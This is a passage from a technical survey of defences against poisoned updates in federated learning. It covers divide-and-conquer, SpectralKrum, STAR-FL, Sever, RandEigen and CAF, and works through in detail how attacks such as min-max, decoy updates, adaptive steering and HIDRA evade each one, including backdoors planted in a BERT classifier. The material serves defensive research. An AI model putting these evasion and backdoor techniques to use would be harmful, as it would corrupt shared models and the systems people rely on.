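| D | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 4.5 | 0 | Kept |
| E | (4, 0, 4, 0) | 8 | 0 | Dropped |
| F | (4, 0, 4, 0) | 8 | 0 | Dropped |

On parameters 1 and 3, the average is (2, 2). Subtracting it changes client C's values from (0, 1) to (−2, −1) and E's from (4, 4) to (2, 2). The leading component is the rising diagonal, along which E and F score highest. On parameters 2 and 4, E and F are exactly at the average, so the server drops A and B, the two most unusual honest clients.

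The average of C and D is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The four honest clients average (1, 0, 1, 0), and a plain average of all six clients would have been (2, 0, 2, 0). The rule halved the error but also discarded the updates of two honest clients. PCA on all four parameters would have dropped only E and F.

Each repetition removes a set number of clients even if its sample contains no poison, so more repetitions remove more attackers but also more honest clients. Sampling works better against attacks that spread over many parameters. If an attacker changed only one of ten million parameters, a sample of 10,000 would include it on average once in a thousand repetitions.

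Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the rule with earlier robust aggregation rules. By default, 20% of the clients were hostile. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that any of their attacks caused.

| Data and network | Earlier rules | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 11.6 | 1.8 |
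| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.4 | 1.9 |

In all four cases, the most damaging attack on divide-and-conquer was one they had designed against it, which makes the low figures more convincing.

### What distance checks miss

Many of the earlier rules measure distances between updates. Krum, published in 2017, picks the single update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed their min-max attack to pass these distance checks. All the hostile clients send the same update, which is the honest average plus a shift. The attacker makes the shift as long as possible while keeping the hostile update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

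This condition allows a long shift when the model is large. Suppose 40 honest clients and 10 hostile ones send updates with 10,000 parameters, and each parameter has a standard deviation of 1 among the honest clients. An honest update is then about √10,000 = 100 from the honest average, and two honest updates are about 141 apart. If the hostile updates are shifted by 100, they are also about 141 from each honest update, so they pass the distance check, even though the honest updates have a standard deviation of only 1 in the direction of the shift.

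PCA detects this attack easily. The hostile group adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 100² = 1,600 to the variance along the shift, while chance differences among the honest updates produce a variance of at most about 230 in any direction. To keep the shift out of the leading component, the attacker must shorten it to about 38, which reduces its effect on a plain average of all 50 updates from 20 to less than 8. The attacker can still do some damage, and in the experiments the rule left losses of 2 to 6 points.

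### When honest clients hold different data

That calculation assumes that honest updates vary equally in all directions, as they might if every client held the same mixture of data. The robustness guarantees for divide-and-conquer also assume that honest updates come independently from one distribution. In practice, clients hold different data, such as the photographs on one person's phone or the scans of one hospital's patients, so honest updates point in different directions.

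In an invented example, a server receives ten updates. Four honest clients have only pictures of animals and four have only pictures of vehicles, which puts their updates at +5 and −5 along one direction. Two hostile clients send updates that are both at distance 6 along another. The variance is 0.8 × 25 = 20 along the first direction and only 0.2 × 0.8 × 36, or about 5.8, along the second, so the leading component separates animals from vehicles. The hostile updates score zero on it, and a server that drops the two highest scores drops two honest clients.

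Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested uneven data with FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from 3,400 people, with each client holding one person's writing. They report that divide-and-conquer did substantially better than earlier rules on FEMNIST when the attacker did not know the honest updates. This claim is narrower than the ones they make for the other three data sets.

### A subspace learned from past rounds

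*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by finding the components from earlier rounds. The server stores the last 50 combined updates, discards the longest and shortest 10%, and runs PCA on the rest. This assumes that honest training moves the model mostly within a small subspace. The stored updates should also contain less poison than new client updates, since each has already gone through the defence.

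The server projects each new update into this subspace and keeps the updates closest to their neighbours there, as Multi-Krum does. With ten clients and two assumed hostile, it keeps six. It then applies a residual test to those six and discards any that lie too far outside the subspace. Finally, it averages the remaining updates and adds the result to the store.

The threshold for the residual test is the 98th percentile of the stored updates' own residuals. The stored updates are averages, but each new update comes from a single client. If clients differ independently, an average of six updates has a residual only about 1/√6, or 41%, as long as that of a single update, so this threshold could reject most honest updates. When the test rejects all six new updates, the server keeps only the one with the smallest residual.

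Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. They divided the classes among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even the shares are. They set α to 0.1, which makes the shares very uneven, so some clients hold only a few of the ten classes. They compared the method with eight other rules in seven scenarios, one of which was training without an attack. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over all rounds, with two hostile clients. DnC-PMF is a form of divide-and-conquer, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

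| Attack | SpectralKrum | DnC-PMF | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Sign flip | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive steering | 49.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 39.6 |
| Buffer drift | 47.5 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 54.7 |
| Min-max | 48.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Label flip | 39.0 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Backdoor | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 57.5 |

SpectralKrum's clearest gain came against adaptive steering, an attack on its subspace check. The attacker estimates the subspace from the models the server sends out, splits the desired change into parts inside and outside it, and scales the outside part to the length the residual test allows. For example, if the threshold is 2, a change with 6 units inside and 8 outside becomes one with 6 inside and 2 outside. SpectralKrum scored ten points higher than the geometric median and about four and a half points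 higher than the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

But DnC-PMF and Multi-Krum did slightly better. Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds both under adaptive steering and buffer drift, but in their figures it ties only with Multi-Krum, and only under buffer drift.

SpectralKrum had no consistent advantage against label flipping or min-max attacks because the hostile updates lay mostly within the subspace. They do harm through their direction there, which a residual test does not measure. In this version of min-max, the attacker moves each parameter from the honest mean by a multiple of that parameter's spread. The geometric median and the trimmed mean do not need to identify the hostile clients, because they use all or most of the honest updates, which outweigh the two hostile ones.

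The result for label flipping does not contradict the clear plots by Tolpegin and colleagues. They used clients with similar data, pooled updates from many rounds, and examined only the parameters for the relabelled class. SpectralKrum processes complete updates one round at a time, from clients with very different data. The attackers in its experiments also shifted every label to the next class, so the attack affected more than one output.

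SpectralKrum was less accurate with no attack than under five of the six attacks, and only label flipping reduced its accuracy further. The threshold problem described above and the loss of at least four clients out of ten in every round may be part of the reason. Given this pattern, chance probably accounts for differences of several points, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. The paper also sets the default number of components to 50, although trimming leaves only 40 stored updates to compute them from.

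Accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show whether the backdoor's trigger worked. Tripathi and colleagues discuss the trigger's success only in general terms, saying that most of the rules weakened the backdoor without removing it. SpectralKrum was the slowest rule, taking 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 0.17 for DnC-PMF and 0.008 for Multi-Krum.

### Suspecting the clients that agree too well

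Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, treat updates that lie close together as suspicious, because hostile clients share a goal and so send similar updates, while honest clients with different data send varied ones. Krum relies on the opposite assumption, that updates close together are trustworthy.

The server reduces each client's final-layer update to its scores on two components and splits the clients into two clusters. Within each cluster, it computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It treats the cluster with the higher average similarity as hostile. A second check compares each update with a running average of the same client's past updates to catch attackers who send poison only in some rounds.

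After removing the suspect updates, the server adds up the signs of the remaining updates for each parameter. If the positive and negative signs nearly balance, it moves that parameter in the opposite direction from the average, on the assumption that the disagreement comes from poisoned updates.

The main experiments used 20 clients, half of which took part in each round. Hostile clients added a plus sign to pictures of one class and relabelled them. The backdoor results below are for experiments in which 30% of the clients were hostile.

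| Data | Success with plain averaging | Success with STAR-FL | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with STAR-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52% | 7% | 59.3% | 53.6% |

The full defence clearly works against this attack, but it is hard to tell how much the PCA step contributes. Tabassum and Wu tested each part alone with 10% of clients hostile. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 4.6% of the time with the PCA check, 6.5% with the history check and 4.7% with the sign rule. They report no undefended result at that level, so the attack may have been weak to begin with.

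The similarity check's assumption that hostile updates resemble each other also fails in most of those rounds, because at most one hostile client took part. Only two of the 20 clients were hostile, and with half of the clients taking part in each round, both were present in 24% of rounds. In the other 76%, the check would still have labelled one of its two clusters as hostile.

The effect on honest clients depends on how the server combines the two checks. In the paper's text, the server removes an update only if both checks flag it, but in its algorithm, one flag is enough. The algorithm's rule would discard many more honest updates.

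Uneven data can also make the clustering check fail. In the example of four animal clients, four vehicle clients and two hostile ones, the best division into two clusters separates animals from vehicles and puts the hostile pair with one of them. If the pair joins the vehicle clients, that cluster's average similarity is about 0.34, while the four animal updates are identical and average 1. The check would then label the animal clients hostile and accept the attackers.

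For uneven data, Tabassum and Wu therefore choose the number of clusters from the data and omit a step that rejects outliers. Even so, the attack succeeded more often as the data became more uneven.

| Division of data, 30% hostile | Fashion-MNIST: success | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.6% | 90.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% |
| α = 1.0 | 9.1% | 88.2% | 10.6% | 56.3% |
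| α = 0.5 | 20.1% | 79.2% | 13.0% | 42.7% |

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the uneven data rather than the defence, since plain averaging also does worse with such data. The paper does not report plain averaging at these settings, so the two effects cannot be separated. It also did not test data as uneven as that in the SpectralKrum experiments.

### Attackers who know the check

Tabassum and Wu assume that attackers know nothing about the server's rule. When they tested attackers who poisoned every round, added noise to their updates and used several triggers at once, the backdoor still succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attacker who knows the rule could do more by measuring how suspicious an update looks and adjusting it before sending it.

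Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, gave attackers even more information, letting them know the aggregation rule and see all the honest updates before sending their own. The researchers attacked seven defences in a 20-client system trained on CIFAR-10, and counted a defence as broken when the backdoor succeeded more than half the time. One hostile client was enough to break Krum, a limit on the length of updates, and a method that retrains the finished model on clean data. Two were needed to break FLAME, which combines clustering with length limits and added noise, and two versions of a rule based on medians of group averages. Four were needed to break Multi-Metrics, which scores each update on three measures of distance.

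None of the seven selects clients with PCA, so these results don't directly test PCA-based defences. Fenaux and colleagues also design an attack on BART-FL, which runs PCA on the updates, compares their directions and splits them into two clusters, much as STAR-FL does. Their attacker computes the server's projection and keeps the hostile updates close to the centre of the honest ones within it, but far enough from each other that they do not look too similar. The attack is a plausible threat to STAR-FL too, but Fenaux and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

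### Could decoy updates hide others?

An attacker with several clients might sacrifice some of them as decoys, as in the earlier example of a cluster hidden behind more extreme points. The divide-and-conquer rule seems vulnerable to this. Suppose 50 clients take part, ten of them are hostile, and honest updates have variance 1 in every direction.

If all ten hostile updates sit at distance 6 along one direction, they determine the leading component and the server drops them. Suppose instead that the attacker places four decoys along a second direction, two at +10 and two at −10, and leaves the other six in place. The decoys add a variance of 8 along their direction and the other six add 3.8 along theirs, so the leading component lies along the decoys' direction. The server again drops ten clients, this time the four decoys and six honest clients. The six remaining hostile clients make up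 15% of the 40 left and move the average by 0.9. Without any defence, the original ten would have moved it by 1.2, so the attack keeps three quarters of its effect.

Repeating the test with new samples of parameters would not solve this, because every repetition starts again with all 50 updates. If the attacker spreads the decoys' change over many parameters, the decoys can dominate each sample. As in the earlier example, the server would have to remove the decoys and then recompute the component.

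So far this is only a derivation. Tripathi and colleagues, Tabassum and Wu, and Fenaux and colleagues did not test an attack in which some updates capture the leading component to protect others. In the min-max attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, all the hostile updates are identical, so none acts as a decoy.

In the buffer-drift attack on SpectralKrum, hostile clients add a small, slowly growing change to otherwise honest updates, so that the stored history and its principal components turn towards the attacker's direction. This resembles the boiling frog attack on network monitors more than a decoy attack, since every update does part of the harm. SpectralKrum's accuracy was no lower under this attack than without one.

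The attack on Multi-Metrics is closer in purpose. Because the defence scores updates relative to one another, Fenaux and colleagues trained the hostile updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest clients. With four hostile clients, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time. This shows that hostile updates can distort a relative score enough to be selected, but the Multi-Metrics score does not depend on a leading principal component.

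### What safeguards cost unusual clients

The simplest protection, the limit on update length discussed earlier, makes it harder for a few hostile clients to capture a component but does not stop a patient attacker. In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, a single hostile client that always sent an update of exactly the permitted length installed a backdoor that worked 90.5% of the time, while the model remained 87.9% accurate. They found that any limit tight enough to prevent this would greatly reduce accuracy.

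A tight limit on update length harms honest clients with rare data first. The shared model fits their data poorly, so they may need to send long updates. If the limit is 10 and such a client sends an update of length 40, the server reduces its influence to a quarter. This is milder than excluding the client, because its update still moves the model in the right direction.

Checking each layer separately can reveal a change that variation in the rest of the model would hide. If the final layer holds 1% of the parameters and every parameter varies equally, the honest variation in that layer is a tenth as long as in the whole update. A hostile change confined to that layer is therefore ten times as large relative to the honest variation when the layer is checked alone. Tripathi and colleagues suggest running PCA layer by layer but leave it to future research.

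Each added check also creates another chance of a false alarm. With 20 layers and a false alarm rate of 1% for each, an honest client would fail at least one check 18% of the time if the checks were independent. False alarms are particularly likely in the final layer, because its parameters correspond directly to classes. A client with pictures of only two classes will send an unusual final-layer update even if its labels are all correct. Excluding that client may also remove much of the training data for those classes. On CIFAR-10, with STAR-FL's PCA check alone, the model recognised 69.2% of clean pictures of dogs, the class under attack. Adding the history check lowered this to 63.8%.

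Comparing a client's updates with its own earlier ones is fairer to clients whose data are always unusual, because the server checks only whether the client has changed. However, this penalises honest changes, since a hospital that buys a new scanner may send updates unlike its earlier ones. A new client also has no record to compare against. A shared history has a similar drawback, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace adapts slowly when the clients' data really do shift.

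Individual records also go out of date when there are many clients. In STAR-FL's main experiments, each client took part in about every second round. In the FEMNIST experiments by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the server chose 60 of 3,400 clients per round, so each client took part about once every 57 rounds on average. By the time a client returns, the shared model has changed, so even a client whose data have not changed may legitimately send a different update.

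## Filtering gradients along the direction of greatest variance

Decoys can get other hostile updates past divide-and-conquer because each repetition starts again from the full set of clients. A filter can avoid this by recomputing the leading component after every removal and stopping only when no direction has a suspiciously large variance. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes such a filter. It scores individual training examples by their gradients, so it also works outside federated learning, with most models trained by reducing an error.

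### Fit, score, remove and refit

Sever repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to the current data as usual.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector of the resulting table, which is the leading component of the gradients.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto this vector.
6. Stop if the scores add up to less than a threshold. Otherwise, remove some of the highest-scoring examples and return to step 1.

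These steps resemble the spectral-signature check but use gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient determines how it changes the model's parameters during training, so an example that does real damage should have an unusual gradient.

Suppose nine honest examples have a single feature x, which is either 1 or −1, and an outcome of 2x. The model predicts w·x, so w should be 2. The attacker adds one example with x = 9 and an outcome of −2, which changes the best fit to w = 0. Ignoring a constant factor, an example's gradient for squared error is its feature times the model's error, so at w = 0 each honest gradient is −2 and the poisoned one is 18. The gradients average zero, as they must at the best fit, so each example's score is its gradient squared, which is 4 for the honest examples and 324 for the poisoned one. Once Sever removes the poisoned example, refitting gives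 w = 2.

Filtering by error size would not single out any example, because the model is off by 2 on all ten. Checking the features would reveal the point at x = 9 here, but with hundreds of noisy features, a point at that distance would no longer stand out.

The version of Sever with a proof draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, then removes every example that scores above it. As with the filters for robust PCA, this removes more poisoned examples than clean ones on average if the poisoned examples account for most of the total score. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of the data in each of a fixed number of rounds.

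They filter the gradients only after a complete fit. A learner could instead filter at every training step, but a round of filtering takes more computation than a training step, and they found that few of the extra rounds removed anything.

### Why a large bias needs a large variance

Let σ be the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction. The attacker controls a share ε of the examples, and their mean lies at a distance D from the clean mean. The overall mean then moves by b = εD, which is the bias. As before, the separation between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. Substituting D = b/ε gives

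added variance = (1 − ε)b² / ε

The added variance grows with the square of the bias and, for a given bias, is larger when the attacker controls fewer examples. The next table shows what an attacker needs to move the mean by σ.

| Share poisoned | Distance from the clean mean | Variance added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100σ | 99σ² |
| 5% | 20σ | 19σ² |
| 10% | 10σ | 9σ² |
| 20% | 5σ | 4σ² |

A check of the variance along the leading component therefore detects any large bias. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses the same division into honest and corrupt groups to show that, for the attack it studies, the leading component lies almost exactly along the attacker's direction.

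Suppose the filter stops when no direction has a variance above kσ², where k is a constant. The added variance cannot exceed this limit, so

b ≤ σ√(kε / (1 − ε))

For ε = 10% and k = 1, the bias is at most σ/3. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

In practice, k has to be larger than 1, or the filter would discard many honest examples. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, report that earlier work used values of k between √20 (about 4.5) and 9. For ε = 10%, the lower value allows a bias of up to 0.70σ and the higher value allows up to σ.

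The choice of threshold matters in the earlier example of 50 clients, where four decoys protect six other hostile updates. The variance along the decoys' direction is 8.8, including the honest updates' share. With a threshold of 4.5, the filter removes the decoys and recomputes the component. It then finds a variance of 5.0 along the other hostile direction and removes the remaining six hostile updates. With a threshold of 9, the filter removes nothing, and the hostile updates move the average by 0.72.

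The filter also shifts the mean when it removes clean examples, but the same calculation bounds this shift. Removing a tenth of the clean examples moves their mean by at most σ/3.

No method can reduce the error below order √ε without assuming more about the clean data. Suppose 90% of the gradients are at zero and 10% are at 3.33σ, which gives a variance of σ². The true mean is 0.33σ if all of them are clean, but zero if the distant ones are poisoned. Since the data are identical in both cases, any estimate must be wrong by at least σ/6 in one of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that methods with smaller errors need either strong assumptions, such as normally distributed data, or heavy computation.

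In Sever, the bias also measures how well the final model fits the clean data. The average gradient of all the remaining examples is zero at the best fit, so the bias equals the length of the clean examples' average gradient. Sever's main theorem bounds this length by a constant times σ√ε, with at least 90% probability. A short average gradient means that small changes to the model would barely reduce its error on clean data. If the error function is convex, and so has no false minima, the model is also close to the best possible one.

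### Drug design and spam

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with six baselines. One removed nothing, one was a version of RANSAC, and the other four removed examples with extreme features, large errors, large gradients and gradients far from the average, respectively.

The first task with real data was to predict how strongly molecules affect a protein, using 3,084 training examples with 410 features. The attack pushed a linear regression towards predicting zero for every molecule. The second task was to recognise spam among emails from the energy company Enron, using 4,137 training examples with 5,116 features. The attacks on this task came from earlier work on evading outlier detectors.

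| Task and measure | Share injected | Without poison | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam, share of test emails misclassified | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |

The spam figures are each method's worst result over 96 versions of the attack. No version defeated every baseline, so a defender who happened to pick the right baseline for a given attack would have done better than these figures.

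On the drug data, Sever did only slightly better than the best baseline. Most baselines did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly good data and so increased the proportion of poisoned examples. The poisoned examples scored normally on the baselines' measures but had clearly extreme scores on the leading principal component of the gradients.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tuned attacks against Sever. In a classification task with synthetic data and up to 3% poison, the worst of 56 attacks raised Sever's error from 5.8% to 9.05%. With a filter that removed examples with large errors, the classification error exceeded 30% when 1.5% of the data was poisoned. In all these tests, the filters removed a share of the data based on the true amount of poison, which a defender would have to guess.

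The spam experiment also shows why filtering takes several rounds. With 3% poison and two rounds, Sever's error stayed below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks examined, but was much higher for the other six, reaching 13.53%. In those six, some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero at first because the classifier sorted them correctly. Removing other poisoned emails changed the classifier, which then misclassified these, and their scores rose. A third round brought the error down to at most 7.4% for all six. Recomputing the component without also refitting the model would miss this form of masking, since a gradient of zero has no unusual direction.

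Sever's guarantee does not fully explain these results. For linear regression, it requires a number of examples proportional to d⁵/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of poison. With 410 features and 10% poison, that is about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants. The method also relies on clean gradients having a small variance in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and they leave a version of Sever for such data to future work. Clean variation can therefore hide poison in the gradients, as it does in the representations of backdoored images.

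### Poison that stays below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the variance just below it, so that the filter removes nothing and the bias is nearly the largest that the proof allows. If the clean standard deviation in the chosen direction is σ, then with 10% poison and a threshold of √20·σ², the bias can reach 0.63σ. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack of this kind, called HIDRA, and proved that its bias is of order √ε. The upper bound is therefore tight, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

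A bias of this size may be tolerable, but the published filters allowed much more bias in large models. These filters compute a covariance matrix with one row and one column per parameter. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the matrix's leading component takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so one round of filtering would take about 57 days for a small image network with 320,000 parameters.

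Zhu and co-authors made the filters practical in 2023 by splitting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each chunk separately. But this lets the attacker add a bias to every chunk. The chunks are at right angles to one another, so the squares of their biases add up. If each of c chunks has a bias b, the total is

√(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√c

The number of chunks is proportional to the number of parameters d, so the total bias is of order √(εd) instead of √ε. Much simpler rules, such as taking the median of each parameter, have bounds of the same order. For a model with a billion parameters, the total bias could be 1,000 times the bias in one chunk.

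Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on federated learning with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. All the clients had similar data. The table shows the loss of accuracy with a chunked filter that reweights the updates much as the filters described earlier do.

| Data | Parameters | Bias relative to one chunk | Points lost, attacker sees all updates | Points lost, attacker sees only its own |
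|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 18 times | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 18 times | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 41 times | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points under the same conditions. The measured bias grew with the square root of the number of parameters, almost exactly matching the theoretical prediction. Even with 5% of clients hostile, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by more than 70 points.

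The filter used one threshold for all chunks, which gives the attacker more leeway in chunks where honest updates vary less than the threshold allows. Choudhary and colleagues argue that setting a separate threshold for each chunk would leave the bound unchanged, because each threshold would still have to exceed its chunk's honest variance. They did not test this version, so the exact losses may depend on the common threshold.

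They also argue that the heavy computation is unavoidable, because for some data any filter with the stronger guarantee would have to find the direction of greatest variance. But a server can find that direction without computing the large covariance matrix. With 100 clients, it can compute the 100 × 100 table of inner products between the centred updates, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor. For the MNIST network, this takes about 100² × 320,000 = 3.2 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. Choudhary and colleagues mention approximate methods that need a similar amount of computation. A server with few clients can therefore avoid chunking, but the table takes far more computation when a filter has to compare many thousands of gradients.

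### Filters that cover every parameter

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes RandEigen, a filter that needs less computation. Two of its authors also co-wrote the HIDRA paper. RandEigen shortens every update by random projection. Each new number is a random mixture of all the original parameters, so an attacker cannot hide a change in parameters that the filter skips. For a network with about 260,000 parameters, the paper's formula gives roughly 1,250 mixtures, assuming it uses the natural logarithm.

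The server finds the leading component of the shortened updates and removes each client with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that component. It repeats this until the largest variance stops changing or it reaches a limit on rounds or removals. It then averages the remaining clients' full updates. The method has no fixed variance threshold for an attacker to stay under, and the server does not need to know the clean variance in advance.

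Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 20% of clients hostile. The language task was to classify the sentiment of sentences with BERT, a model with about 134 million parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen, HIDRA | Chunked filter, HIDRA | Plain average, HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
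| Sentiment | 92.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Filtering took about two seconds per training step, compared with 32 to 42 for the chunked filter. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) later used RandEigen in its experiments, and likewise reports that earlier filters with comparable guarantees had to process 1,000 parameters at a time because of memory limits.

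However, HIDRA targets chunked filters with a known threshold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA overfits to such thresholds, and they did not design a new attack against RandEigen. Their results show that RandEigen stops HIDRA, but an attacker who knew RandEigen's rule might do better.

The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. It covers at most one hostile client in 12 and bounds the bias by √20·(2/ε + 2) times σ. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it rises as the attacker's share falls, from 188σ at ε = 5% to 903σ at ε = 1%. For the image network at ε = 5%, the bound for simple rules is only about √(εd) = 114 times σ, ignoring its constants, so the new bound is no better. The proof also limits how many clients the filter may remove, by stopping it when fewer than a share 1 − 5ε remain, but this safeguard has no effect at ε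 = 20%, where that share is zero.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, replaced the threshold differently. Their Covariance bound-Agnostic Filter (CAF) requires only an upper bound, f, on the number of hostile clients out of n. Each update starts with a weight of 1. As in the earlier filter for robust PCA, the server lowers the weights of updates with high scores in each round, and it stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f. It then returns the weighted mean from the round in which the greatest variance in any direction was lowest. The server can therefore still use an earlier mean if later rounds remove only honest updates and make the estimate worse.

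According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), CAF guarantees a squared error of order f/(n − 2f) times σ², the largest variance in any one direction. With f = 5 hostile clients out of n = 50, the factor is 5/40 = 0.125, so the bias is at most about 0.35σ, ignoring constants. Many guarantees for other rules use the total variance over all directions instead. If honest updates vary equally in 10,000 directions, the total is 10,000 times the largest, and the resulting bound on the bias is √10,000 = 100 times looser. The difference matters when honest clients add random noise to every parameter for privacy, as in the setting Allouah and colleagues studied.

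Random projection can also speed up rules that compare distances, such as Krum and the geometric median. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* that it multiplies the bound on the squared error from hostile clients by (1 + e)/(1 − e), where e is the permitted distortion of squared lengths. For 100 clients and a 1% chance of failure, their formula requires about 8,000 mixtures when e is 0.5, and the error bound triples. With e at 0.1, the bound rises by only 22%, but the formula requires about 199,000 mixtures. Zuo and colleagues criticise divide-and-conquer because it samples only some parameters, so an attacker can hide changes in the others. Their method fixes that problem, but the rules it speeds up still use only distances, so a shift like the one in the min-max attack can pass even though it would dominate the leading component.

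### A small bias can still carry a backdoor

The guarantees of all these filters limit the error in an average. This protects against attacks that need a large error, such as HIDRA, which ruins the whole model, but a backdoor may need a much smaller one. Sever's guarantee, for instance, concerns the model's error on clean data, so a model could satisfy it and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

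A small bias can also build up over many training steps. Suppose a server averages about 100 updates per round, and honest updates have a standard deviation of σ in the attacker's direction. The honest variation in the average is then about 0.1σ per round. Because this variation is random, it adds up to only about σ over 100 rounds, while a constant bias of 0.63σ, the amount left by the filter in the earlier example, adds up to 63σ. Honest clients would normally reverse a change that hurt them, but they have little reason to reverse one that affects only inputs with the trigger.

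Filters stop some known backdoors because those backdoors produce unusual gradients. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a backdoor in the sentiment classifier worked every time with plain averaging and 6.6% of the time with RandEigen. Two backdoors in image classifiers worked 20% to 35% of the time without a defence and 3% to 14% of the time with RandEigen. In ordinary training on a single data set, RandEigen also reduced the success rates of two attacks that made the model misclassify chosen inputs, one from 87% to 4.2% and the other from 93% to 3.1%. In each case, the poisoned gradients lay far from the clean ones along the leading component.

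None of these attacks was designed to keep its gradients close to the clean ones. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) warns that small changes within the spread of honest updates evade distance-based filters, and that attackers can tailor a backdoor to a specific defence. Lee and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that add little bias per step from the scope of their defence. They mention an existing backdoor, Drupe, which makes the representations of poisoned examples statistically indistinguishable from those of clean ones. They write that defences that limit the bias would not stop an attacker who could do the same with gradients.
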